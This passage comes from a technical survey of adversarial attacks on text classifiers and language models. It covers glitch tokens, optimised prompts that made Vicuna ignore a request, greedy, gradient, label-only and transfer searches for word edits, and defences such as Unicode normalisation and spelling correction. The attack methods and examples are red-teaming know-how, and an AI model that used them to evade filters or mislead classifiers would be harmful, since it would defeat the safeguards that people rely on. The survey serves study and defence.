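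Land and Bartolo found traces of both patterns. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to its embeddings, and those of untrained tokens are close to zero. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and the GPT-NeoX and Pythia models apply it only to parameters that a training step uses, so the embeddings of untrained tokens don't shrink to zero in these models. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-3B and continued its training. The added tokens that stayed under-trained changed less than the others, and weight decay pushed their embeddings towards zero.

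An embedding near its random starting value contains no information about the token's meaning or spelling. If decay has reduced two embeddings almost to zero, the model also receives nearly the same numbers for both tokens, which is not far from the old "unknown" symbol. (Many models rescale the numbers in their first layer, which can restore some of the difference.)

The output embedding changes at every step, whether or not the token occurs. A token's score as the next token is the product of its output embedding w and the model's final hidden state h. With the usual measure of error, the gradient for one token's output embedding is

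(p − y) h,

where p is the probability that the model gave this token, and y is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0. Leaving weight decay aside, each prediction therefore changes its output embedding to

w_new = w − η p h.

This moves w away from h and lowers the token's score for the same hidden state by η p |h|². The decrease gets smaller as p falls, but it never becomes an increase.

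Suppose that a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and all of them start with a probability of 0.00002. Each update pulls the correct token's output embedding towards h with a factor of 1 − 0.00002 = 0.99998 and pushes every other token's embedding away with a factor of 0.00002. One occurrence in the training data can thus offset about 50,000 pushes. An untrained token is only pushed away, so its probability keeps falling until the model can hardly produce it, even if a user asks the model to repeat it.

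Training pushes the output embeddings of all untrained tokens away from the same hidden states, so they drift in a similar direction. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same embeddings for input and output, so an untrained token's input embedding doesn't stay near its starting value either.

### "SolidGoldMagikarp" and a systematic search

Such tokens became widely known in February 2023 through *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023). "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username that, with a leading space, is a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Rumbelow and Watkins found a set of such tokens that caused a previously undocumented failure in these models, and they report that the output included insults aimed at one of the two researchers. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at a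 setting where the answers should be identical because the model always chooses the most probable token.

By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT, although the tokens still caused odd behaviour in its test environment for developers. The post that described the failure gave no reliable way to find such tokens in other models.

Land and Bartolo developed one and applied it to 24 openly published models. They first ranked the tokens by signs of poor training. If a model has separate input embeddings, the sign is the length of the input embedding, since weight decay or a small starting value keeps it short. If input and output share an embedding, they measured how closely it points in the same direction as the embeddings of tokens that are known to be unused:

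distance = 1 − (w · u) / (|w| |u|),

where u is the average output embedding of the unused tokens. A distance of zero means that w and u point in exactly the same direction. Bytes that UTF-8 never uses are a convenient source of such reference tokens.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. Their prompts contained repetitions that would make a normal token very probable as the next one. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% with every prompt. These are the results for nine of the models, with the last column calculated from the other two:

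| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
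| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

Land and Bartolo report that typically 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary is under-trained. Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model's training texts as well as on the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same tokeniser, but OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same collection of texts, while OLMo's developers reused the tokeniser and trained the model on other texts. GPT-J also reused GPT-2's tokeniser, and it has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

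The method is well supported for OLMo, whose training data are public. The signs of poor training correlated strongly with how often each token occurred in these data, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also tested OLMo's entire vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. The shortcut of testing only the top 2% had found 175 of them (their main table gives 178). The shortcut probably missed more for Qwen1.5, because 83% of the tokens tested were confirmed and there may be many others just below the cut-off.

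The strict threshold also leaves out tokens that cause problems only sometimes. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead measured the uncertainty of the model's predictions, which was higher on average for glitch tokens than for normal ones in the models it tested.

Some untrained tokens are useless to an attacker who can only type text. For example, the tokeniser of Cohere's Command R models has more than 1,400 emoji tokens that it never produces when it splits text. Other tokens appear only in certain positions. The token for "SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space, so the tokeniser splits the name differently when it follows a bracket or a quotation mark.

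Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of closed models, so Land and Bartolo asked the models to repeat suspicious strings. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some strings also caused problems in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none of those did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently have a different tokeniser.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have tokens they can't handle properly. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including several from 2026. They asked each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

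| Model | Failed at least one task | Failed to repeat the token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 17.2% | 9.1% |

These percentages don't show that the problem has become worse since Land and Bartolo's study, because the two studies' tests are too different to compare. Llama 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related and have vocabularies of the same size, yet the confirmed share is 0.43% in one study and 9.1% in the other. Tang and colleagues used a single prompt for the repetition task and required an exact match, so a model may have failed just by leaving out a space at the start of a token. They also included tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo had excluded. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens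 in each model failed only the letter-counting task, which a model can fail even for a token that occurred often in training.

The figures therefore don't show what share of a modern vocabulary is under-trained, but the study gives good evidence that many of the failures come from the token rather than from the text it stands for. Tang and colleagues replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell exactly the same string, without changing the model. When they searched for the best replacement for each token, an average of 85% of the glitch tokens passed all three tasks. Splitting each token into the two pieces BPE had merged to make it fixed between 38% and 44% in the three models where they tried this. For ordinary words, by contrast, splitting the text in an unusual way usually makes a model's answers slightly worse.

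In one of their examples, the model was asked about "fort awesome", which consists of normal tokens, and described a library of icons. Removing the space produced the glitch token "fortawesome", and the model described a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues also tested five models on more practical tasks, using 2,000 glitch tokens per model. The models had to answer questions about something with the token in its name, copy a text exactly or complete a name in program code. They averaged 45.2% accuracy with the glitch tokens and 67.8% with the replacements. None of these tasks resembles classifying film reviews, so the results don't show how often a glitch token would flip a label. A username in the middle of a review would also be much easier to notice than a swapped letter.

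The evidence for the largest commercial models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on a bug report in an OpenAI forum and two posts on the website LessWrong, not on tests of their own.

### The paper BSI cites

Maus and colleagues looked for short prompts that make a generative model produce something unexpected. They did this with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a language model, Vicuna 13B. In both cases they had a program search for the sequence of tokens that minimises

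E[ℓ(R)],

the average loss over the model's responses R. The loss ℓ measures how far a response is from what the attacker wants. For images, it was low if an image classifier recognised a chosen subject, such as a dog. For text, it was low if another language model, GPT-2, found the response very improbable.

The search works with embeddings, because these can change gradually while tokens can't. But the target model accepts only text, so each embedding x has to become a token again before the program can test the prompt. The program chooses the token t from a fixed list whose embedding g(t) is closest to x:

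t = argmin |g(t) − x|.

Every token in the finished prompt therefore comes from a vocabulary. For Stable Diffusion, the prompts had four tokens, and the program used the tokeniser and embeddings of CLIP, a model that relates text to images. One prompt, "louisiana argon hilton deta", produced pictures of lizards, though none of its four tokens did so alone.

For Vicuna, the program put six tokens in front of a normal request. When "intent oder ranch delegate source every" came before "Explain list comprehension in Python," Vicuna ignored the request and wrote a German welcome to a YouTube channel. The six words make a strange combination, but all are common English words except "oder", which is German for "or".

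However, the program took the tokens for the Vicuna experiments from a small BERT model, and Vicuna received them as text and split them with its own tokeniser. A word that is one token for BERT may be several for Vicuna, so some of the words may have had no token of their own in Vicuna's vocabulary. This is the closest the experiments come to BSI's wording, but Maus and colleagues don't report how Vicuna split the words or whether it mattered. Vicuna could still represent all of them because it is based on Llama, whose tokeniser uses byte fallback.

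The text results also need some care. Maus and colleagues raised the improbability of the responses considerably, often by a factor of ten, and they describe the outputs they show as nonsensical or irrelevant. But one of these outputs is a fluent German version of an English sentence that Vicuna was supposed to correct. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it probably rates any German sentence as improbable. The attack did change the language of the answer, but the answer still made sense.

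The paper is a poor source for the phrase in BSI's guide, because it shows that unusual sequences of known tokens can change a model's output but doesn't test tokens outside the vocabulary. It also fits poorly in a list of minor modifications. Maus and colleagues contrast their method with typos, synonyms and paraphrases, which alter an existing text and have to preserve its meaning. Their own prompts are written from scratch or added to a request. In the Python example, the attack adds six words to a five-word request.

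BSI may have meant glitch tokens, since Rumbelow and Watkins's post was more than a year old when version 1.1 of the guide appeared in April 2024. Land and Bartolo's study came out a month later. The wording "unusual sequences of tokens, and tokens that hardly occurred in training" would have described both findings accurately.

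## How an attacker chooses the edits

An attacker can choose from many possible edits, such as misspellings, look-alike characters, rare synonyms and odd tokens. Most of them leave the model's answer unchanged, so the attacker has to search for one that works.

Roth and colleagues break an attack down into four parts: a goal, a set of edits, constraints on the result and a search method. For the film review, the goal is a wrong label, the edits might be look-alike characters and synonyms, and the constraints exclude variants that change the meaning too much. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, writes the problem as two conditions,

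F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε,

where x is the original text, x′ the altered one and F(x) the label that the model gives to x. Sim is an automatic measure of similarity, and ε is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts.

Trying every variant works only for very short texts. If each of n words has k substitutes, there are (k + 1)^n variants, because each word can also stay as it is. With ten substitutes per word, the seven-word review has 11^7 = 19,487,171 variants, and testing them all at ten queries a second would take more than three weeks. TextFooler allows up to 50 substitutes per word and was tested on IMDb reviews averaging 215 words, so a review of average length could have up to about 10^367 variants.

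### A greedy search by hand

Most attacks avoid this by measuring progress. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, score each variant by

score(x′) = 1 − P(correct label),

which rises as the model loses confidence in the right answer. The attacker can then improve the text one edit at a time, even if no single edit flips the label.

The counting classifier from the discussion of rare synonyms is simple enough to attack on paper. "Terrible" has a weight of 2.1 and "dull" has 0.8. Suppose that "film" has −0.1, "ending" has −0.3 and the other words have none. (All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the probabilities calculated from them.) The weights add up to d = 2.5, so the probability of "negative" is 92%. The attacker first removes each word in turn to see how much it matters:

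| Word removed | d | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 0.4 | 60% |
| dull | 1.7 | 85% |
| a, with | 2.5 | 92% |
| film | 2.6 | 93% |
| ending | 2.8 | 94% |

This is word-importance ranking. "Terrible" comes first, so the attacker restores the full review and tries three substitutes for that word. The best one stays in the text, and the attacker moves on to "dull":

| Word | Substitute | d | P(negative) |
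|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | terribel | 2.0 | 88% |
| terrible | execrable | 1.5 | 82% |
| terrible | **terrib1e** | 0.4 | 60% |
| dull | boring | 0.6 | 65% |
| dull | tedious | 0.1 | 52% |
| dull | **du1l** | −0.4 | 40% |

The label flips and the search stops. It took one query for the original review, seven for the removals and six for the substitutes, or 14 in total. In general, the method needs

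1 + n + mk

queries, where m is the number of words for which the attacker tries substitutes. Testing all the variants with three substitutes per word would take 4^7 = 16,384.

A plain greedy search skips the ranking and tests every substitute for every word before each edit. In this example, it would find the same two edits with 1 + 21 + 18 = 40 queries. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, while in the ranked version it grows in proportion to the length. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries for film-review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 for full IMDb reviews.

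TextFooler leaves words like "a" and "with" alone, and if several substitutes flip the label, it keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, considers both how important each word is and how much its best substitute would lower the model's confidence in the correct label. This avoids editing important words that have no useful substitute, but it needs more queries.

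Removing words one at a time can also give the wrong ranking. In "an awful, terrible film", either adjective may be enough for a language model to recognize a bad review. Removing just one would then barely change the score, and both would look unimportant.

### The white-box shortcut

An attacker with the model's parameters can estimate the effect of many edits at once. The loss J is the model's error on the text, for example −ln P(correct label), and its gradient shows how J would change if the numbers in an embedding changed slightly. Replacing token a with token b changes the embedding from e_a to e_b, so the estimated change in the loss is

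ΔJ ≈ g · (e_b − e_a),

where g is the gradient at that position. The dot means that the attacker multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for single characters. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 characters has 13,800 possible single-character replacements. Testing each one separately takes 13,800 runs of the model. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward run to compute the loss and one backward run to compute the gradient.

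The counting classifier shows how accurate such an estimate is. Its weights act as one-number embeddings, and at d = 2.5 the gradient with respect to a weight is −0.076. For the change from "terrible" to "terrib1e", the estimate is (0 − 2.1) × (−0.076) = 0.16, while the true increase in the loss is 0.43. For "execrable", the estimate is 0.08 and the true increase is 0.12. Both estimates are too low because the loss curves upwards, but they rank the two substitutes correctly.

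With a large network, even the gradient's ranking of candidate edits can be wrong. Roth and colleagues note that the method assumes a nearly linear loss and treats the rest of the text as fixed. They think neither assumption usually holds, although the search tends to succeed anyway. As a compromise, attackers often use the gradient to make a shortlist and then test each candidate directly.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news text character by character and sorts it into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one report changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence. When the attack could alter up to 10% of the characters, the classifier gave more than 90% of the texts a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy was about two points lower on the altered texts than on the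 originals.

The method did much worse with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two replacements in each film review, and each new word had to have a similar embedding to the original and be the same part of speech. These constraints left hardly any edits to choose from, so full knowledge of the model was of little use. They found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

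When an attacker submits the tokens chosen by a gradient search as text, the target's tokeniser may split that text into different tokens. The same problem came up with the prompts of Maus and colleagues.

### Wider searches

A greedy search never undoes an edit, so it misses combinations in which the first step looks poor. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the best partial solutions, for example eight, and extending all of them. A genetic algorithm keeps a larger population of altered texts and combines the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population, but moves each text towards the best versions found so far.

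Yoo and colleagues compared these methods under the same rules. The table gives their results for BERT on sentences from film reviews, with three sources of substitute words. HowNet is a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The query counts are averages for successful attacks with WordNet.

| Search method | Success, embeddings | Success, WordNet | Success, HowNet | Queries, WordNet |
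|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 24 |
| Ranked by removal | 17.0% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 40 |
| Plain greedy | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 65.8% | 81.2% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 65.6% | 80.0% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 65.4% | 82.4% | 2,078 |

The source of the substitutes affects the success rate more than the search method does. Even the weakest search with WordNet succeeds more than twice as often as the best search with embeddings. Yoo and colleagues point out that new attacks often change both the search and the rules, so a higher success rate may only mean that the rules were looser. The studies of synonyms showed that looser rules can also let in substitutes that change the correct label.

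The methods that need many queries gain little over beam search. For longer texts, Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words first, because the number of queries beam search needs also grows with the square of the text's length. On Yelp business reviews with WordNet substitutes, beam search needed an average of 9,674 queries for a success rate of 67.3%, while ranking by removal needed 238 for 54.3%.

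### Attacks that see only the label

All of these black-box searches use the model's confidence. An attacker who sees only the label can't rank the words by removing them one at a time. Many label-only attacks therefore start with enough edits to make the label wrong, then undo as many as they can without restoring the correct label.

Suppose the attacker starts with "A du1l fi1m with a terrib1e ending." The counting classifier gives d = −0.3 and the label "positive". Restoring "film" leaves the label at "positive", so the attacker keeps the original word. Restoring "dull" brings back "negative", so that edit has to stay, and the same happens with "terrible". The attacker finds the same two edits as the search with confidence scores, using four queries. The number is low partly by luck, because the first guess already had the wrong label and only one unnecessary edit.

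Recent work focuses on attacks that need few queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) tested budgets of 50 to 500 queries per text. It reports that its search, which looks for a few decisive "pivot words", fooled a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model on film-review sentences more often than other label-only methods did. With 100 queries, it succeeded on 50.6% of such sentences against one of its target models, but on only 16.8% of Yelp reviews, which typically have too many words to test each one even once within that budget.

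*LBA* (2026), another label-only attack for small budgets, fooled the chat model LLaMA-7b-chat by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious". The paper says that adversarial texts should be imperceptible to people, and presents this one as an example of superior similarity and fluency. Most readers would notice "buttocks" in a review, so a high automatic similarity score does not guarantee that an edit is imperceptible, though LBA's search may well have done better than its rivals.

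### Edits made for another model

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target by first attacking a different model, perhaps a downloaded one, and then submitting the edited text to the target. This succeeds only if the edits transfer, meaning they also work on a model they were not made for.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* describes the transfer of its examples between models as moderate, but that overstates the result for film reviews. BERT's normal accuracy on IMDb reviews was 90.9%. It scored 90.2% on altered reviews that had fooled one older network and 87.9% on those that had fooled another. Transfer was stronger in a sentence-comparison task, where BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 67.7% on one set of altered examples and 59.3% on the other. But the sentences in that task average only eight words, and a single bad synonym can change the correct answer.

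Transfer was also weak for the instructions given to larger models. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered the instruction that comes before each question, so that one edit could affect the answers to a whole set of questions. Word replacements chosen for the small model T5-large lowered ChatGPT's score by an average of 18% relative to its original score, but most other combinations lost less than 10%. Some altered instructions improved the results of the model they were transferred to.

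This matters for the study's result on GPT-4, which lost an average of only 8%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues considered a direct attack on GPT-4 too expensive, so they tested it only with instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may look robust only because those edits transfer poorly.

### What choosing adds over chance

An attacker chooses where to edit and what to put there. Researchers can measure how much this search contributes by comparing the chosen edits with the same number of random ones, and they use different experiments to test each choice.

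*Is BERT Really Robust?* tested the choice of words by replacing the ranking with a random selection. TextFooler still looked for the most damaging substitute, and the share of altered words stayed the same:

| Task | Words altered | No attack | Random words | Ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 16.7% | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics | 22.0% | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
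| Comparing two sentences | 18.5% | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

The figures are BERT's accuracy. In film reviews, altering random words cost about 18 points and choosing the words cost another 57.

Ranking mainly reduces the number of edits, so it matters most when the attacker can make only a few. Yoo and colleagues found that a random order did almost as well as the ranking with two of the three sources of substitutes, but they let the search try every word. A random search then reaches "terrible" eventually, after some useless edits to other words.

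The choice of replacement matters too. In the film-review tests by Mozes and colleagues, the most damaging synonyms lowered accuracy far more than randomly chosen ones.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made a similar comparison for models that continue a text. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia and selected a fixed share of the token positions at random. At each position, a version of HotFlip drew up a shortlist of 50 tokens from the gradient, tested them and kept the worst one if it increased the loss. For every accepted edit, a control text received a random token in the same position. The loss is the average surprisal per token, −ln P, and these are the results for four of the six models:

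| Model | 5%, random | 5%, chosen | 30%, random | 30%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

GPT-2's loss was 3.92 on unaltered text. At the 5% rate, random tokens raised it by 0.89 and chosen tokens by 1.46, about 1.6 times as much. Chosen tokens raised loss more than random ones in all six models at both rates.

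Most of the advantage seems to come from testing the shortlist rather than from the gradient. When Chan and colleagues tried only the gradient's first choice at each position, GPT-2's loss at the 30% rate was 8.91, slightly above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, the loss reached 11.65. The comparison is rough because the search skips any position where it finds no harmful token, which probably happens more often with a single candidate.

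The experiment may also understate what an attacker could do, since the positions were random. But the loss appears to include the replaced tokens themselves. An odd token is hard to predict even if it doesn't make the rest of the text harder to predict, so the replaced tokens alone may account for part of the increase.

### Comparing kinds of edit

Chan and colleagues also compared six kinds of random change. They replaced characters with arbitrary ones or with neighbours on the keyboard, replaced tokens or words with random ones, replaced words with WordNet synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within part of the text. Besides the loss, they measured how much the model's continuation differed from the one it wrote for the original text, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 model:

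| Change | Loss at 5% | Difference in output at 5% | Loss at 30% | Difference in output at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 0.54 | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring keys | 5.91 | 0.51 | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 0.18 | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 0.21 | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 0.13 | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 0.11 | 6.02 | 0.39 |

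The 5% rates for character edits and word edits aren't directly comparable. Editing each character with a probability of 5% damages about 23% of five-letter words, while a 5% rate for words affects only one word in twenty. This difference matters when reading the table, where character edits appear by far the most harmful at 5%. The rows for random words and synonyms are easier to compare because both rates are per word. Synonyms do much less damage, as expected from replacements with a related meaning.

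The order also depends on the measure. At 30%, random tokens cause the highest loss, but random characters change the output most. The differences in output were similar for the Qwen models, so the general pattern doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-2. However, all six models are small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

Random changes can't show which kind of edit is most useful to an attacker who searches. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, compared three attack programs on film-review sentences. Their targets were BERT and four related classifiers, which are small by current standards. The table shows the lowest and highest values across the five models:

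| Attack | Edits | Misclassified | Words altered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTAttack | Words suggested by BERT | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| TypoAttack | Typing errors | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |
| ChecklistAttack | Words from a fixed list | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | 2 |

Replacing words fooled the classifiers more often than adding typing errors did. The typing errors changed fewer words but took about three to four times as many queries. Vitorino and colleagues doubt that an attacker could send so many similar queries to a real service. That depends on the service, since a program can send 400 queries within minutes if nothing limits it. The misclassification rates are also less precise than they look. All 15 are multiples of ten, and the paper doesn't report how many texts it used, so the sample may have been very small.

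*PromptRobust* covers larger models and more tasks, from film reviews to translation and arithmetic. Replacing words in the instructions lowered performance by an average of 31% or 33%, depending on the attack program. Character edits lowered it by 17% or 21%, rephrased instructions by 22%, and added text by 11% or 12%. Word replacements were the most effective edits in both studies.

But *PromptRobust* did not search equally thoroughly for each kind of edit. The programs that replaced words and characters tried many candidates on each model. One of the two programs that added text appended a fixed phrase such as "and true is true", and the rephrased instructions were translations from six other languages. The misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added to reading tests suggest that a well-chosen sentence might have done far more harm. Vicuna and Llama 2 also account for much of the average.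 Across all attacks, they lost 69% and 51% respectively, while ChatGPT lost 18%.

### When there is no label to flip

An attack on a film-review classifier succeeds if it flips the label, and filters that work as text classifiers are vulnerable in the same way. A model that writes text has no single label to flip. According to Roth and colleagues, attacks on such models have no standard goals, so each study has to define its own.

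Some attacks aim for a specific change, such as making a particular word appear in the output. Roth and colleagues give the example of a program that correctly translates "Save me it's over 100°F" into German. When the attacker changes the temperature to 102°F, the program translates it as 22°C. The edit alters the meaning slightly, but 22°C is wrong for either sentence.

Other attacks only try to make the output worse, which requires a measure of quality. For arithmetic problems, a researcher can check the final number. For translations, *PromptRobust* uses BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences the output shares with a reference translation. A good translation can get a low score just because it uses different words than the reference.

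An attacker who measures how much the output changed doesn't need a reference answer, but a change isn't necessarily an error. Chan and colleagues divide the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one output into the other, by the length of the longer output. Suppose a model normally answers "The answer is 48." and the distance counts characters. If an edit to the input makes the model write "The answer is 84.", the difference is 2/17, or 0.12. If the edit makes it write only "48", the difference is 15/17, or 0.88, although the answer is still correct.

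A success rate for generated text also needs a cut-off for how much the answer must change, because almost any edit changes a few words of a long answer. Many models choose randomly among probable next tokens, so even two answers to the same input differ. With these models, a researcher has to measure this variation first and count only changes that exceed it.

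## What defends against these edits

The easiest defence is to clean the text before it reaches the tokeniser, because this needs no change to the model. Cleaning can completely undo edits that use homoglyphs or invisible characters.

### Restoring the characters

Unicode contains variants of many characters, such as a full-width "ｅ" for use alongside Chinese and Japanese text. Normalisation converts such variants to a standard form. The form called NFKC replaces every character that Unicode lists as a variant of a plainer one, and combines letters with accents stored as separate characters. Unicode doesn't list the Cyrillic "а" as a variant of the Latin "a", so NFKC leaves it unchanged.

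| Input | Unicode number | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width ｅ | U+FF45 | e |
| Mathematical bold 𝐞 | U+1D41E | e |
| Superscript ² | U+00B2 | 2 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | unchanged |
| Cyrillic е | U+0435 | unchanged |
| Digit 1, as in "terrib1e" | U+0031 | unchanged |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | unchanged |

NFKC can also damage honest text. It turns "10²" into "102", which changes the answer to an arithmetic problem.

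A defender needs a separate table of look-alikes to convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a". The Unicode Consortium publishes one with about 6,565 entries. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, describes it as a tool for detection rather than normalisation. A program replaces each character in a string with its entry in the table to get the string's "skeleton". Two strings with the same skeleton look alike, so a website can refuse the user name "аdmin" with a Cyrillic "а" because its skeleton matches that of "admin".

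A skeleton is a poor input for a language model. The table maps the digit 1 to the letter l and 0 to O. This repairs "terrib1e" but turns "10 out of 10" into "lO out of lO". The table also conflicts with NFKC. One example, from paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, is the long s (ſ) of old books, which NFKC maps to "s" and the table maps to "f", so the result for "ſtory" depends on which step runs first. The table lists only single characters, so it also misses pairs such as "cl" for "d", as paultendo notes in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*.

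Applying the table to every text would harm people who write in non-Latin scripts. Five of the six letters in the Russian word "хорошо" ("good") have Latin look-alikes. Replacing them gives "xopoшo", which looks the same but is mostly Latin letters, so the defence would create the kind of edit it is supposed to remove.

A safer rule is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts, such as "terriblе" with seven Latin letters and one Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) has a section on detecting such mixtures. The rule leaves "хорошо" unchanged, but it misses words that an attacker can spell entirely in look-alikes, such as "ace" with the Cyrillic letters а, с and е. Some ordinary words also mix scripts, such as the Japanese word for T-shirt, "Tシャツ", which starts with a Latin letter.

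Removing invisible characters requires similar care. Deleting the zero-width space from inside "terrible" restores the word, but deleting every invisible character would misspell some Persian words and break up many emoji. Persian spelling uses a zero-width non-joiner inside words, and these emoji consist of several symbols held together by a zero-width joiner.

Deleting control characters isn't always enough either, because a hidden "x" before a backspace stays in the word and letters stored backwards stay reversed. The program has to delete or reorder the letters as a screen would. Alt and colleagues list image processing as a possible aid for checking inputs. For example, a program could draw the text as an image and run text recognition on it, which recovers what a reader sees however the characters are stored. This takes far more computing time than a table, though, and can introduce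 errors into clean text.

### Correcting spelling and merging synonyms

Ordinary misspellings such as "terribel" pass through all of these steps. A spelling corrector compares an unknown string with the words in a dictionary, usually by Levenshtein distance, which is the edit distance counted in single characters. From the nearby words it picks the word w with the highest value of

P(w) × P(s | w),

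where P(w) is how common the word is and P(s | w) is how likely somebody is to type the string s when they mean w.

Spelling correction can fail on the altered "du1l" because "dull", "dual" and "duel" are all one replacement away. A corrector trained on keyboard slips has no particular basis for choosing "dull", but one that accounts for look-alike characters does. If the corrector picks "duel", the classifier receives a correctly spelled word with the wrong meaning, which may be worse than the typo.

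*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) reports a test of a trained word recogniser placed in front of a BERT sentiment classifier. Without the recogniser, one character edit chosen by an attack lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. With the recogniser, accuracy under attack was 75%, so it recovered about two thirds of the loss without any change to the classifier.

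A corrector that checks words one at a time can't detect "weak" in place of "week", and no corrector can detect that "84 apples" was originally "48 apples". Correctors also change words that were right. One that uses an English dictionary may turn the film director's name "Coen" into "Coin", and it would do much worse with a Spanish review. A defender can reduce this harm by identifying the language first and leaving names alone, but then an attacker can try to make a word look like a name.

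Synonym swaps need a different defense. Alt and colleagues suggest using synonym lists, or grouping similar embeddings, so that words with related meanings get the same representation. If "terrible", "awful" and "execrable" all become the same symbol, swapping one for another has no effect on the classifier. But the classifier can then no longer tell the words in a group apart, such as "good" and "great" when predicting ratings on a five-star scale. Careless grouping of embeddings could also merge opposites such as "fast" and "slow".

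### Random segmentation and bytes

A developer can also train the model to handle broken words. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced one way to do this in *BPE-Dropout* (2020). Their tokeniser skips merges at random during training, so the model is trained on the same word split in many different ways. Zheng and colleagues used random skipping only to test finished models.

The toy tokeniser needs all seven merges to build "terrible". If it tries each merge once and has a 10% chance of skipping it (a simplification of the real method), the word stays whole with a probability of 0.9^7, or about 48%. Otherwise, the model receives fragments such as "terri".

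Without dropout, "terri" comes only from "terrific" and so counts as praise. With dropout, each "terrible" produces a separate "terri" with a probability of

0.9^4 × (1 − 0.9^3) = 0.178,

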